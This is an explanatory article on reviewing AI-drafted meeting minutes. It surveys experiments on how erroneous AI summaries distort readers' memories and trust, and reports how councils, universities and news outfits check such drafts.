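In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (2026), Sim, Eiger and Kohno repeated the road-sign experiment with AI summaries. They used two 25-second animated clips in which a red car reaches a junction, turns right and hits a pedestrian, who gets up and meets the driver. The only important difference was that the junction had a stop sign in one clip and a yield sign in the other.

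They first had OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite summarise each clip five times, with instructions to be factual and not to speculate. Of the 20 summaries, 19 did not mention that the car hit the pedestrian. On average, the summaries left out 51.6% of the details the researchers had listed as central, and 12 added things that were not in the clip, such as extra vehicles. In one summary, the pedestrian never entered the road. These figures are a poor guide to minutes, because the software had to interpret animated video, whereas minutes come from a transcript in which someone has usually stated the decision. The researchers also used only two clips and one prompt.

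In the memory experiment, American adults watched one of the clips and read a summary of it 24 to 48 hours later. The researchers had edited one of ChatGPT's better summaries to name either the right sign or the wrong one. Participants then answered 12 two-choice questions about the clip. Хусаинов (2026), in *Ошибочные резюме ИИ могут искажать воспоминания о событиях*, a Russian news report on the study, says that 360 people started and the main analysis included 328.

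In the test, 83.6% of participants whose summary named the right sign chose the right sign, compared with 44.8% of those whose summary named the wrong one. The second figure is close to chance. Participants answered the other 11 questions correctly 91.4% of the time on average, so they had not forgotten the clip as a whole.

The gap of almost 39 percentage points probably overstates the damage to memory. Every participant read a summary that named a sign, so the 83.6% includes people who knew the sign only because they had just read about it. Some of those who answered wrongly may never have noticed the sign in the clip and simply believed the text. Either way, someone checking minutes from memory would recall the wrong detail as correct.

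Memory also led to wrong objections. Of the people who had an accurate summary, 16.4% chose the other sign. If Anna's memory were this unreliable for every line of a draft with 30 statements, three of them false, she would dispute about 1.3 of the false statements and 4.4 of the true ones. She would probably do better, because few lines in minutes are as easy to overlook as a road sign. But if she corrects the draft from memory alone, some of her corrections will be wrong, like the change from £14,000 to £12,000.

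Believing that an AI wrote the summary made little difference. Among people who read the wrong sign, 46.3% of those who thought the text came from an AI answered correctly, compared with 43.4% of those who thought a professional transcriber had written it. The researchers also found no reliable link between the effect and participants' trust in AI or how often they used chatbots. The effect therefore seems to be separate from automation bias, and a reviewer who distrusts the software could still be affected.

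The experiment tested a false detail, not an omission. However, another question asked whether the scene took place by day or at night, which the summary did not mention, and 96.6% answered correctly. The question was easy, but the result suggests that people can still remember something the summary left out, at least when asked about it. If Ruth asked "Did anyone vote against?", Anna would probably remember Daniel's raised hand.

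### Looking for errors and replaying the footage

In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of protecting people's memories. Their 432 participants read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident. A day later, they read an AI-generated police report that was either accurate or contained false information, then took memory tests and gave their views of the incident.

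The false information significantly impaired participants' memory and influenced how they saw the incident, especially among people who identified strongly with the police. A committee member might likewise be more easily misled by minutes that favour their own side, although the experiment can't show that.

One safeguard had participants look for errors in the report as they read it, and the other had them watch footage from an officer's body camera. The journal abstract describes both as "largely effective" at reducing the effects, while the team's conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), describes the protection as partial. Together, these suggest that the safeguards helped a good deal but did not remove the problem.

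It takes little effort for a secretary to look for errors by reading the draft as a list of statements that may be wrong. But the draft may have changed the secretary's memory of the meeting. The recording is slower to use but provides new evidence. Anna would do best to replay the few passages that deal with decisions, names, dates and money. She should listen before rereading the draft's version because, as Harrington and colleagues noted, an existing transcript can change what people hear.

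These participants had only read about the incident, so their memories may have been easier to change than those of people who had been there. In that respect they were more like a member who missed the meeting and heard about it from a colleague.

### Forgetting what the software contributed

Many secretaries edit minutes in stages, perhaps tidying the draft on the day of the meeting and reading it again a week later. By the second reading, they may not remember which parts came from the software.

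Zindulka and colleagues tested this kind of memory with 184 people. Participants thought of solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean, wrote each idea as a few keywords, and then turned it into a sentence. They used a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences and worked alone on the rest, which gave four combinations. About a week later, they saw the sentences again and had to say whether each idea and each sentence had been their own work or produced with AI.

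| Idea | Sentence | Correct about the idea's source | Correct about the sentence's source | Confidence about the idea's source (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Own | 92.4% | 91.5% | 85.2 |
| AI | Own | 37.7% | 79.0% | 80.0 |
| Own | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% | 80.3 |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% | 78.9 |

When people had put an AI's idea into their own words, they usually claimed the idea as their own. They were still fairly confident in these cases, and their more confident answers were slightly less likely to be right. They seem to have judged who had the idea partly by who wrote the sentence.

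Rewording a draft creates the same combination. Anna might change "Tom will obtain quotes by 31 October" to "Quotes to reach the committee by 31 October". A week later she may recognise the sentence as hers and assume that she took the date from the meeting. She might vouch for the date if a member questions it. Zindulka and colleagues warn that people who mistake AI-generated content for their own may consider a document more reliable than it is.

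The researchers also showed participants sentences they had never seen before. Participants said they remembered working on 39.2% of the new sentences about problems they had worked on, compared with 18.2% of those about unfamiliar problems. They made these mistakes even though the new sentences on familiar problems were meant to stand out, such as one proposing genetically modified "bio-magnetic kelp". A false line in the minutes usually concerns something the committee did discuss, so it may feel familiar for the same reason.

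Participants were inventing solutions rather than recording facts, and they wrote whole sentences from keywords, which is more work than changing a few words of a draft. They also produced 40 ideas in one session, and most did not expect a memory test. A secretary who edits one short document might remember its sources better. It is still a simple precaution to keep the original draft and, on the first pass, mark each line checked against the recording, transcript or notes. Anna can then see at the second reading that she reworded the line about quotes but never checked the date.

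### How far this applies to people in a meeting

People who attended a meeting remember some things better than people who watch a clip. Zindulka and colleagues note that people generally recognise what they produced themselves better than what they read or heard. Priya will probably remember offering to get the quotes, and Daniel will probably remember voting against. Each member is therefore well placed to check the lines about their own words and actions.

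Attendees remember each other's contributions less reliably than their own. The same paper cites research on brainstorming and group recall in which people unknowingly claimed other people's ideas. After an hour's discussion of the wall, several members might remember the suggestion to finish before winter but disagree about who made it. If the draft credits it to Tom, they may accept this even if it is wrong.

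A meeting is also much longer than a 25-second clip, and members may not check the minutes for weeks. Many will read them shortly before voting to approve them. In the 1978 experiments, misleading information had its greatest effect when people received it just before the test, so just before the vote may be the worst time to read a draft that contains an error.

Unlike the participants in these experiments, members can correct one another. Suppose each of five members has a 45% chance of remembering a detail correctly after reading the wrong version, roughly the figure for the road sign. If their memories were independent, at least one member would remember it correctly about 95% of the time. But their memories are unlikely to be independent, because everyone has read the same draft and a detail that one person missed at the meeting was probably easy for others to miss. The member who is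 right also has to speak up, perhaps against four colleagues who remember it the other way. Majority agreement among people who have read the draft is therefore weak evidence that the draft is correct.

The wording of Anna's question also matters. "Can you confirm that the quotes are due by 31 October?" gives Priya the false date, much as "smashed" suggested a violent crash. Anna can avoid this by asking, "Did we set a date for the quotes?" Wording matters in the same way when an AI assistant questions people about a meeting. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 200 people watched a video of a crime, and some then answered misleading questions from a chatbot, which amplified false memories.

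Notes taken during the meeting avoid most of these problems. They can be wrong or incomplete, but they don't change when Anna reads the draft.

### Writing down a recollection before reading the draft

None of these experiments compared people who wrote down what they remembered before reading a summary with people who read it first, so the case for writing first is an inference, though a fairly strong one. If Anna lists what she remembers before opening the draft, nothing on her list can have come from it. If she makes the list afterwards, she can't tell which items she would have remembered without the draft. Ziadeh and Knoche's finding that people rely less on AI when they form a view first also supports writing first.

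Writing her list before reading the draft might not protect her memory. After reading the draft, she could come to believe that the October deadline is correct and that she forgot to write it down. She should therefore treat the list as evidence and check the transcript wherever the list and the draft differ, even if the draft now seems right to her.

The list only needs the decisions, the person responsible for each action, any dates and sums, and any votes against, so Anna could make it from her notes in a few minutes. She then has to compare it with the draft in both directions. She goes through the draft line by line and finds a deadline that is not on her list, then goes through her list and finds that Daniel's vote is missing from the draft.

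Anna's list also has gaps, including anything she didn't notice in the meeting. When the list and the draft disagree, she should check the recording or transcript. If the organisation has deleted both, she can ask the person concerned an open question. Agreement between the list and the draft is reassuring only if she wrote the list before reading the draft.

Anna can leave the draft unopened until she has finished her list, but the other members can't easily do the same if the notetaker has already emailed them the summary. To get their independent recollections, an organisation has to turn off automatic distribution and ask for corrections to the main decisions before it circulates the draft. For example, Ruth could read each decision aloud at the end of the item. Members can then object while the discussion is fresh, and the recording will contain an agreed version of what they decided.

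## Reports from organisations that review AI-drafted minutes

Several organisations have described publicly who reviews their AI-drafted minutes and how much time the software saves. The accounts below give some idea of how much checking a reviewer has time for and what people complain about. None includes a count of the errors that reviewers missed, so they can't be used to calculate a detection rate.

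### University secretaries and town clerks

The University of Cambridge has more than 200 formal committees, and ten are taking part in the trial that ai@cam describes. Staff are comparing Microsoft Copilot, Claude Team and ChatGPT Business, and experienced administrators edit whatever the software produces. Staff don't use AI to record highly confidential discussions. Jackie Hall, a manager at the Clinical School, judged the tools to be "about 80% of the way there", which is an impression of how much work remains rather than a measure of accuracy.

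The Cambridge team is tracking time savings and asking secretaries, chairs and subject experts for feedback. It aims to cut the time spent on minutes and similar tasks by more than half. Each of the ten committees meets four to eight times a year, and the team estimates that halving the work on minutes could save around 25 person-days a year. That would leave about 25 person-days for 40 to 80 meetings, or roughly two to five hours per meeting, which is enough for a secretary to replay many meetings in full.

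Heather Minor, the town clerk of Long View, North Carolina, told the local government news site Smart Cities Dive that she used to spend four to eight hours on each meeting's minutes and now spends half an hour to an hour. She uses ClerkMinutes, made by HeyGov. According to Government Technology's *AI Takes the Drudgery Out of Compiling Meeting Minutes*, the software drafts minutes from an agenda and a recording, and the clerk corrects the draft in an editor similar to Google Docs.

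Minor used to play 15 to 30 seconds of the recording, stop it and type what she had heard. This was slow, but she heard the whole meeting again as she wrote. In 30 to 60 minutes she could replay only a short meeting, with little time left for editing, so some of the time she saves may be time she used to spend listening to the recording. She can still go back to it, since she carries a handheld recorder. In WSOC-TV's *City, town clerk jobs shift as new AI tool enters scene*, she calls the recorder "my lifeline during a meeting".

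Minor also believes the software has made her minutes more accurate. She sometimes transposed numbers when typing, but ClerkMinutes got every number right after a recent budget meeting. This is one clerk's account of one meeting, and Smart Cities Dive does not explain how she checked the numbers. All three outlets interviewed the same clerk, so their reports are not independent evidence.

The city council of Clearfield, Utah, states at the top of its minutes for 10 February 2026 that it used Otter.ai and ChatGPT to help produce a draft, that people reviewed, edited and fact-checked the draft, and that the City Clerk is responsible for the final content (Clearfield City Council, 2026). The council included the same note in its minutes of 23 September 2025 (Clearfield City Council, 2025), but there was no such note at the top of its minutes from four weeks earlier. City policy also requires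 staff to review all AI-generated content before using it.

Clearfield's council approved the February minutes six weeks after the meeting, and the city recorder certified them as a "true, accurate, and complete record". The Florida League of Cities' *City Spotlights* calls the city's practice "a clean example" of combining AI drafting with human review. The note shows who is accountable, but not whether the reviewer used the recording, how long the review took or what changed.

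A few small errors seem to have remained after both the review and the council's approval. The minutes call the police chief, Kelly Bennett, "Chief Kelly" in one place and "Chief Bennett" elsewhere, and they give two versions of a visiting engineering firm's name. Either the software or a person could have introduced these errors. They are harmless and easy to spot in the published text, unlike a wrong deadline or a missing objection.

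### The UK government's Minute tool

The Incubator for AI (i.AI), a UK government unit, built Minute to turn meeting recordings into minutes and other documents. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Minute (GOV.UK)* describes a review screen with the transcript beside the draft. NDX:Try, a government service for trying out software, adds that the minutes include citations back to the transcript. Anna could use a citation to check who had offered to get the quotes, but no citation would point to Daniel's vote because the draft left it out.

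Reviewers can edit the draft by hand or give Minute an instruction such as "make it shorter". If a reviewer checks every line and then asks for a shorter version, Minute may drop or change something they have already approved, so they would need to check the new version too.

i.AI tested Minute with English councils in 2025. Local Government Association's *Community led innovation in local government* reports that i.AI chose 25 of the 52 councils that applied, and 22 of them took part, with more than 400 users. They tried the tool in committee meetings, safeguarding reviews, staff supervision and many other settings. Some users said it halved their note-taking time, and one council estimated that it cut the time spent recapping meetings by up to 90%. On average, councils rated their likelihood of recommending it at 8.5 out of 10.

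These councils had volunteered and had enough staff to take part. For the three that withdrew, the most common reason was a lack of capacity, and some also had technical problems. A council whose secretaries are already overworked might see a smaller benefit, or might save time by checking less.

In April 2025, Think Digital Partners' *West Berkshire Council in government AI pilot* reported that i.AI would publish a summary of its findings when the pilot ended. The Local Government Association's report includes some of i.AI's user research, but it is mainly about how the councils worked together and gives no error count for the drafts or the finished minutes. i.AI's page about Minute, *Transcribing and auto-generating meeting summaries*, reports that early users in central government saved an hour on the minutes of a one-hour meeting. In September 2026, the page still described full quality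 assurance and publication of that analysis as "forthcoming".

The councils may know more than this, since many completed their own evaluation reports and the association's checklist for the pilot covered logging issues. But a log would include only the errors that somebody noticed. The 22 councils could have estimated how many errors they missed by each comparing five sets of released minutes with the recordings, which would have given a sample of 110.

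The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (MHCLG) is now developing a successor, starting with case notes for housing officers. In *Building Local Transcribe for local government* (2026), MHCLG promises that an officer will review all AI-generated content before it reaches a case record. This is firmer than the rule in the Local Government Association's *Barking and Dagenham Council*, which describes that council's own drafting tool. Staff there keep "full control to review and edit outputs", but they could have that control and still not read a draft.

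MHCLG also plans continuous automated tests of transcription accuracy, summary quality and bias, partly to move away from periodic manual reviews. These tests could show whether the drafts are improving, but not how many of the remaining errors officers catch. During the first launch, the ministry will track measures such as the time officers spend on case notes and the size of their backlogs, both of which would also fall if officers stopped checking drafts.

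### Three years of complaints about one product

The most detailed account of what users find wrong with AI minutes comes from Japan. *AI for Meeting Minutes* (Arakawa, Yakura and colleagues, 2025) examines the development of ACES Meet, a commercial product that had recorded more than a million meetings by October 2024. The four researchers, two of whom work for the company that makes it, reviewed almost three years of the company's recorded design meetings and held workshops with its employees.

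The first version, released for testing in July 2022, highlighted sentences in the transcript that seemed important, but it did not write minutes. It used rules such as looking for the words "next action". It found many important passages but missed others, so users had to read the transcript themselves to make sure nothing was left out.

In March 2023, the company added minutes written by a language model from a single set of instructions. Users were excited at first, but within weeks they were complaining about missing topics, incorrect details and participants who did not exist. They had hoped the software would replace their work entirely, but they had to reread or rewatch meetings to correct the minutes.

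The third version summarised each meeting topic by topic, using templates for different kinds of meeting. The sales template had sections on budget, authority, needs, timing and competitors. Users reported that this version greatly reduced their work, and they began choosing which meetings to use it for. But they still had to check the summaries carefully, and the software often missed important topics that were not in the template. At the museum, a summary based on a template with a section on repairs to the north wall could cover that discussion well but omit Daniel's remark about the roof.

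Arakawa and colleagues give no error counts, and they learned much of what they know about users through the company's designers and developers. But the company had little reason to exaggerate its customers' complaints, and the complaints match the errors that auditors find. In all three versions, the time-consuming part of the work was going back to the meeting to look for what the software had missed or got wrong.

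The company was reluctant to make users work more interactively with the AI, because customers would have to learn a new way of working and each request to a model costs money. Minuteman, an interactive research prototype from 2023, showed participants a live transcript and summary that they could correct together during the meeting. With it, Priya could have claimed her action while everyone still remembered who had offered. But the members would have been reading the software's version before forming their own recollections, and anyone busy correcting the text might have missed part of the discussion.

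### What the time savings leave out

| Tool or organisation | Reported time | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| ClerkMinutes, Long View | 4–8 hours cut to 30–60 minutes per meeting | The town clerk |
| ClerkMinutes, in general | About 2 hours saved per meeting | The vendor's founder, in Smart Cities Dive |
| ClerkMinutes, in general | About 5 hours saved per meeting | The vendor, in Government Technology |
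| Minute, central government | 1 hour saved on a one-hour meeting | i.AI, which built the tool |
| Minute, councils | Note-taking time halved for some users | Users, through the Local Government Association |
| Minute, in general | 2–4 hours by hand, under 15 minutes with the tool | NDX:Try |
| Cambridge | More than 50% less time | A target |

The vendor's two figures for ClerkMinutes differ by a factor of 2.5, and neither article explains how the company measured them. The clerk's figures imply a saving of 3 to 7.5 hours. These estimates could all be honest, since meetings vary in length and clerks worked in different ways before using the tool.

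NDX:Try compares two to four hours for producing minutes by hand with 15 minutes for generating them with the tool. This comparison is less useful because the 15 minutes appear to leave out the review. *Frontline services*, a UK government page, reports a 50% reduction in note-taking time for Justice Transcribe, a version of Minute for probation officers, but that figure is for case notes.

None of these figures measures how much of the remaining time was spent checking. In i.AI's example, the saving equals the length of the meeting, so a reviewer who replayed the whole recording at normal speed would lose all of it. Replaying only the parts with decisions, names, dates and sums would preserve most of the saving. A secretary who approved every draft unread would report the largest saving, so an organisation has to measure accuracy as well as time to know whether the tool is worth using.

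### Refusals

The City of Perth, in Western Australia, decided against using AI for more of its minutes. Staff had recently started using Microsoft Copilot to help record budget workshops and sessions with councillors. After what PerthNow's *Staff Woes Forcing City of Perth to Turn to AI* (2026) calls a staff exodus, they asked to use it for the three committees on audit and risk, the chief executive's performance, and policy and legislation. *City of Perth Knocks Back Staff Plea to Use AI* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the council rejected the request by 4 votes to 5 on 29 April.

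Deputy Lord Mayor David Goncalves warned that AI can invent things, lose context and credit remarks to the wrong person. He considered the risks "manageable but only with human oversight" and wanted councillors to have confidential access to recordings or transcripts so that they could verify the record. Staff replied that these were working materials that councillors had no automatic right to see under state law, and the council rejected his proposal 2–7. Another councillor, Viktor Ko, asked who would be responsible if the minutes were wrong. Lord Mayor Bruce Reynolds saw no reason to change a method that had worked for years.

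Goncalves's proposal would have given councillors better evidence than notes and memory for checking AI-drafted minutes. But the refusal is weak evidence about Copilot's accuracy, because Palmer reports no specific error that the tool made in Perth.

Other people object to the recording itself. Amy Dufrane, who heads HRCI, an organisation that certifies human resources staff, told Bussewitz that companies should not use AI notetakers "at all". PYMNTS's *The Meeting Bot Nobody Invited Is Now Exhibit A* (2026), citing the *New York Times*, reports that corporate lawyers have begun removing notetakers before meetings start, amid lawsuits over the technology. Reviewing the minutes does not address this concern, because even if Anna corrected every word, the transcript would still contain whatever the committee would rather not have on file.

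### Errors that reached readers

The clearest documented failure involves AI-written newsletters about council meetings. *The Rise of AI Local News* (2025), an article in the journalism magazine CJR, describes Civic Sunlight, a company that uses language models to summarise recordings of local meetings. In November 2024, its newsletter for Concord, New Hampshire, reported that the city council had approved funding for a sports field and a library activity centre. The council had only discussed the field, and the activity centre had been funded years earlier. A local newspaper, the *Concord Monitor*, pointed out the errors.

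Tom Cochran, one of the founders, puts the model's accuracy at about 90 to 95%. This is the company's own figure, and CJR does not explain what it measures. If it means that 95% of statements are right, a newsletter with 20 statements would contain one error on average.

After its early mistakes, Civic Sunlight brought in human reporters by partnering with the *Midcoast Villager*, a Maine news organisation. The reporters use the summaries to find stories and then investigate further. This protects the paper's readers, but CJR does not make clear whether anyone checks each newsletter before it goes out.

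City Bureau, a journalism organisation in Chicago, gives people a larger role. Its Documenters programme pays residents to attend and document local government meetings. *Many Organizations Are Using AI Coverage* (City Bureau, 2026) describes a new feature that uses residents' past notes to draft a briefing for the next person to attend. The briefing covers the public body's background, regular speakers, recent topics and jargon. Editors who know the subject then review and finalise it, and readers can go back to the full notes. The briefings are not minutes, and City Bureau gives no figures for how many errors the editors find. Still, the drafts are based on notes people took at the meetings, and the editors are better placed than an outsider to notice a wrong name.

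Named cases of AI-drafted minutes that passed review with a serious error, or that members corrected at approval, are hard to find. This is only weak evidence that such errors are rare. If a member corrects a draft before the vote, the approved minutes may not show that the software made a mistake or that the secretary missed it. If nobody notices an error, nobody can report it, and an organisation that has deleted the recording may never find out. The Concord errors came to light because a newspaper was covering the same council, but reporters don't attend most committee meetings.

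## How review affects the trust of reviewers and readers

Someone who missed a meeting usually has to take the minutes on trust. For example, a new member of the museum's staff who reads that quotes are due by 31 October has no memory of the discussion and probably no access to the recording. *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between trust (an attitude), reliance (what people do) and trustworthiness (a quality of the thing they trust).

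Surveys about AI-written documents can conflate reviewers' trust in the software with readers' trust in the released minutes. The first affects how closely reviewers check the draft, and the second affects whether readers act on a line or ask someone about it. High trust of either kind can be sensible or foolish, depending on how many errors the text contains.

Readers' trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the document is. Suppose a draft has 30 statements, three of them false, and Anna corrects half of the false ones on average. About 5% of the statements in the released minutes are then false, so a reader who gives each statement a 5% chance of being wrong is well calibrated. A reader who acts on every statement without question trusts the minutes too much, and one who phones Ruth to confirm every decision trusts them too little. To measure calibration, researchers need to know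 both how many errors readers expect in a document and how many it contains, and nobody seems to have published both figures for minutes.

### Engineers who tried AI-drafted minutes

Baeuerle and colleagues surveyed people about minutes specifically. Their software transcribed recordings of online meetings at Bosch, and GPT-4o wrote a short and a long summary of each meeting, both without names. A separate chatbot used stored summaries to answer questions. Engineers from several departments could try both tools on real meetings, and 42 people answered at least part of the survey.

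The drafts needed review. The transcripts had a word error rate of 23% for a clear recording of one speaker and 65% for a mixture of presentation and discussion. One transcript had "centering" for "sintering", a way of fusing powder into a solid. Twelve trial users gave the summaries an average of 2.58 on a scale from 1 (very good) to 6 (very bad). They liked the structure and the clear action points, but thought a human expert would have done better.

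The team proposes a full system in which the convener corrects each set of minutes before it enters a shared database. The paper says this step raises users' trust, but the pilot did not compare trust in corrected and uncorrected minutes. The closest evidence comes from 38 people who rated the importance of four proposed privacy features from 1 (very important) to 6 (not important).

| Proposed feature | Average rating |
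|---|---|
| Easy starting and stopping of the recording | 1.76 |
| Automatic removal of personal data | 1.87 |
| Obligatory manual approval before minutes enter the database | 2.58 |
| Deletion of the recording after processing | 2.58 |

The engineers considered approval fairly important, but less so than control over the recording. The question presented approval as a way to protect privacy, so someone who badly wanted a person to check the facts might still have given it a middling score.

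The engineers often asked for the database to show how firm each piece of information was, for example whether a statement came from an intern or a senior expert. This would help readers decide how much to trust each statement, but it is hard to do when summaries leave out names. The proposed chatbot would make that judgment harder still. If a convener missed an error, the chatbot could repeat it to people who had never opened the minutes. It would list the documents behind each answer, but a reader who opened them would find the same error.

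Baeuerle and colleagues also report that users they had warned about errors viewed the summaries more positively and were more willing to correct small mistakes, while other users became disappointed more quickly. They give no numbers and do not say how they chose whom to warn, so the two groups may have differed from the start. If the observation is right, reviewers can like the software and still correct it, which would be an exception to the pattern in Beck and colleagues' experiment, where people with favourable views of AI accepted more wrong suggestions.

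### When reviewers have doubts but edit no more

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reviewers who trust a draft less change more of it. In the study, 26 researchers and engineers at NASA each edited two AI-written texts of about 300 words on Mars exploration research, and could question a chatbot about the four papers they were based on. For one text, the chatbot's answers had ordinary links to passages in the papers. For the other, the PaperTrail interface split the answers and the papers into separate claims, then marked claims in the answers that the papers did not support and claims in the papers that the answers had left out.

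The researchers measured reliance by how much of the draft survived:

reliance = 1 − (words changed / words in the longer version).

The count ignored common words such as "the" and treated different forms of a word as the same. A score of 1 meant that the participant had made no changes other than these.

| Measure | Ordinary links | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the language model (1–7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
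| Reliance on the draft (0–1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in the edited text (1–7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Ease of use | 5.05 | 4.48 |

Trust fell by 0.44 standard deviations, a moderate drop that is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.015). Reliance did not detectably change, and participants kept about three-quarters of the draft's wording with either interface.

Time pressure may explain much of this. The researchers advised participants to spend about 20 minutes on each task, and the system was slow. One participant wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". PaperTrail may also have reassured some people and alarmed others, so their changes in editing cancelled out. With ordinary links, people who trusted the model more edited less (the correlation between trust and reliance was 0.57). With PaperTrail, the correlation was only 0.06.

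A study of 26 people could also have missed a modest change. It measured reliance with a form of edit distance, which can't show whether the edits removed errors. Still, a secretary who doubts a draft may release it almost unchanged if the committee expects the minutes within the hour. Asking secretaries how much they trust the software is therefore a poor substitute for checking what they release.

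Reviewers at work can also act on their doubts by not using the draft. In *Using LLM-Generated Draft Replies to Support Human Experts*, Bach, Babic and colleagues (2024) studied technical experts at DNV, a company that certifies ships, who could ask GPT-3.5 to draft replies to customers' questions. The drafts frequently needed correction, and the experts, who were "skeptical but curious", decided case by case whether to request one. A secretary whose organisation has made AI drafting standard doesn't have that choice.

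Some people trust AI output without a further human check. In *Usable Is Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) had 63 people, mostly researchers and students, spend about 15 minutes with CoSLR, software that helps to write reviews of research literature. CoSLR pauses until the user approves the search, the choice of papers and the final report. Participants then rated how far they trusted its summaries and reports "without additional human checking". The average was 3.02 out of 5, with 19 people giving a low score (1 or 2), 22 a middle score and 22 (35%) a high one (4 or 5). Those who gave higher scores also tended to expect larger time savings, though the correlation was modest (0.30).

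Islam and colleagues warn that these answers do not show that anyone would skip a check. Some participants may have taken "additional" to mean checking beyond the three approvals, which would make a high score less worrying. The researchers did not measure the summaries' accuracy, so a score of 4 could have been too high or about right.

### Whether a human check makes readers trust AI text more

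Paraschou, Karamanidis and colleagues (2025), in *Ties of Trust*, tested the effect of telling people that a human had validated an AI's work. They showed 29 people in Greece, mostly students, two charts of how polarising political speeches were. Everyone knew that ChatGPT had produced the analysis in the first chart. The researchers told 14 participants that ChatGPT had used a different method for the second chart, and the other 15 that people had validated its results. Both groups then looked at the second chart again, knowing that data journalists had validated it. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they believed the results were accurate.

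| Chart | Group told of validation only at the end | Group told of validation earlier |
|---|---|---|
| First chart | 2.86 | 2.93 |
| Second chart | 3.50 | 3.93 |
| Second chart again, validated by data journalists | 3.86 | 3.93 |

The paper concludes that human involvement significantly increased trust, and the second group's rating rose by a full point. But the first group's rating rose by 0.64 without any mention of validation, perhaps because the second chart looked more convincing, so the second group's rise was only 0.36 larger. When the first group later heard about the journalists, its rating rose by another 0.36. Both comparisons put the effect of validation at about a third of a point, and with groups this small even that could be chance.

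Participants also cared whether they could see the source. They could hover over the first two charts to read the speeches behind them, but they couldn't do this with two later charts on the speeches' emotional tone. The later charts received average ratings of 3.76 and 3.17, although journalists had validated them too. The charts covered different material, so the missing text may not fully explain these ratings. Some participants also doubted that journalists would be neutral about politics. A member who has lost a close vote might similarly doubt the chair's neutrality in reviewing the minutes.

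A much larger survey found a bigger difference. In *Patient Perceptions on the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Edwards, Entwisle and colleagues (2026) asked 1,010 patients in the United States and Europe how much they would trust documents about clinical trials, depending on who wrote them.

| How the document was written | "A lot" of trust | "A lot" or "some" trust |
|---|---|---|
| By AI, without human review | 12.3% | 43.4% |
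| By AI, with human review | 33.4% | 74.7% |
| By people, without AI | 39.1% | 85.6% |

On the broader measure, review restored about three-quarters of the trust that a document lost by being AI-written. But the documents were hypothetical, so nobody had to find an error or act on what a document said. Each person also rated all three descriptions, which makes the contrast between them obvious. Two-thirds of the same respondents agreed that AI "always produces accurate and appropriate text and images", which is hard to reconcile with their low trust in unreviewed documents. The organisation behind the survey also helps research sponsors to produce such documents. The answers date from March 2024, and views may have changed since.

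Neither study told participants how good the reviewer was. Someone who says they would trust a reviewed document "a lot" may be imagining a reviewer who catches nearly everything, but the clinicians in Bedi and colleagues' experiment found only about half of the omissions.

### What happens when a label mentions AI

In a note at the top of its minutes, Clearfield tells readers that AI helped write the draft and that people checked it. Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) used similar wording in an experiment for *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, in which 40 people read short articles from a fictional news outlet. Some articles had no notice about AI, and some had a single line, such as a statement that an AI tool had largely generated the text. Others had a detailed notice that described what the AI had done, stated that human editors or journalists had reviewed the article, and gave an address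 for reporting errors.

Readers trusted articles with the detailed notice less and were less willing to subscribe to the outlet, although about two-thirds of participants preferred that notice. The one-line notice had little effect on trust or willingness to subscribe. Both notices led people to check sources more often, and the detailed one had the larger effect. Each check used a token, and participants believed tokens were in short supply.

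These results don't show that mentioning human review lowers trust, because the detailed notice was also longer and said more about the AI's part in the work, and either difference could have reduced trust. All participants read the articles without a notice before those with one, so practice or fatigue may have affected the comparison. In the interviews, participants said they checked sources mainly because a topic interested them, and secondarily because they had doubts.

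The patients' survey and the news experiment seem to disagree about review because they made different comparisons. Edwards and colleagues compared reviewed AI text with unreviewed AI text and found that review increased trust. Prajod and colleagues compared reviewed AI text with text that didn't mention AI, and found that readers trusted the reviewed text less. The patients also trusted reviewed AI documents less than wholly human ones. A label such as Clearfield's will therefore probably lower trust among residents who had assumed that the clerk wrote the minutes, and raise it among those who had assumed that nobody checked them.

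Findings are also mixed when AI use is disclosed without any mention of review. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which disclosure reduced trust because people saw the use of AI as less legitimate. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports a similar effect on perceived accuracy in a representative British sample, but few wider effects. In *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, 383 people who read texts with an AI label rated their trustworthiness 5.21 on average, compared with 5.38 among 391 people who saw no source. The difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.061).

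Disclosure may increase trust if readers already suspect that AI was involved. Akpinar and colleagues showed research abstracts to 69 people with a background in machine learning or a related subject. They told some participants how each abstract was written and asked the others to guess. The guessers were right 35 times out of 98, about as often as expected by chance. On a scale from −2 to 2, average trust in human-written abstracts was 0.38 among the guessers and 0.78 among those who were told. For human abstracts that an AI had edited, it was 0.28 and 0.83. For wholly AI-written abstracts, it was almost the same in both groups, at 0.51 and 0.54. Being asked to guess may have made people suspicious of every abstract. The high score for edited abstracts may not carry over to minutes, which the AI writes and a person edits.

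*Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a small study of labels on AI-generated images, suggests that lower trust may be an appropriate response to learning how an image was made. Lower trust in minutes may also be appropriate if readers previously believed them to be more accurate than they are. But a label improves calibration only if it lowers trust in wrong statements more than in right ones. ScienceBlog's *AI Disclosure Labels Reduce Trust in True Science Posts* describes an experiment in which AI labels made true science posts less credible and false ones more credible.

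### Influence that readers don't notice

Readers may say they distrust an AI summary and still be swayed by it. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, asked 278 Americans to rate four products, including a camera and a dog lead, that a friend wanted them to buy. Participants rated each product after reading its description, again after reading either an AI summary of customer reviews or four actual reviews, and a third time after reading the other. They then ranked the three sources by helpfulness.

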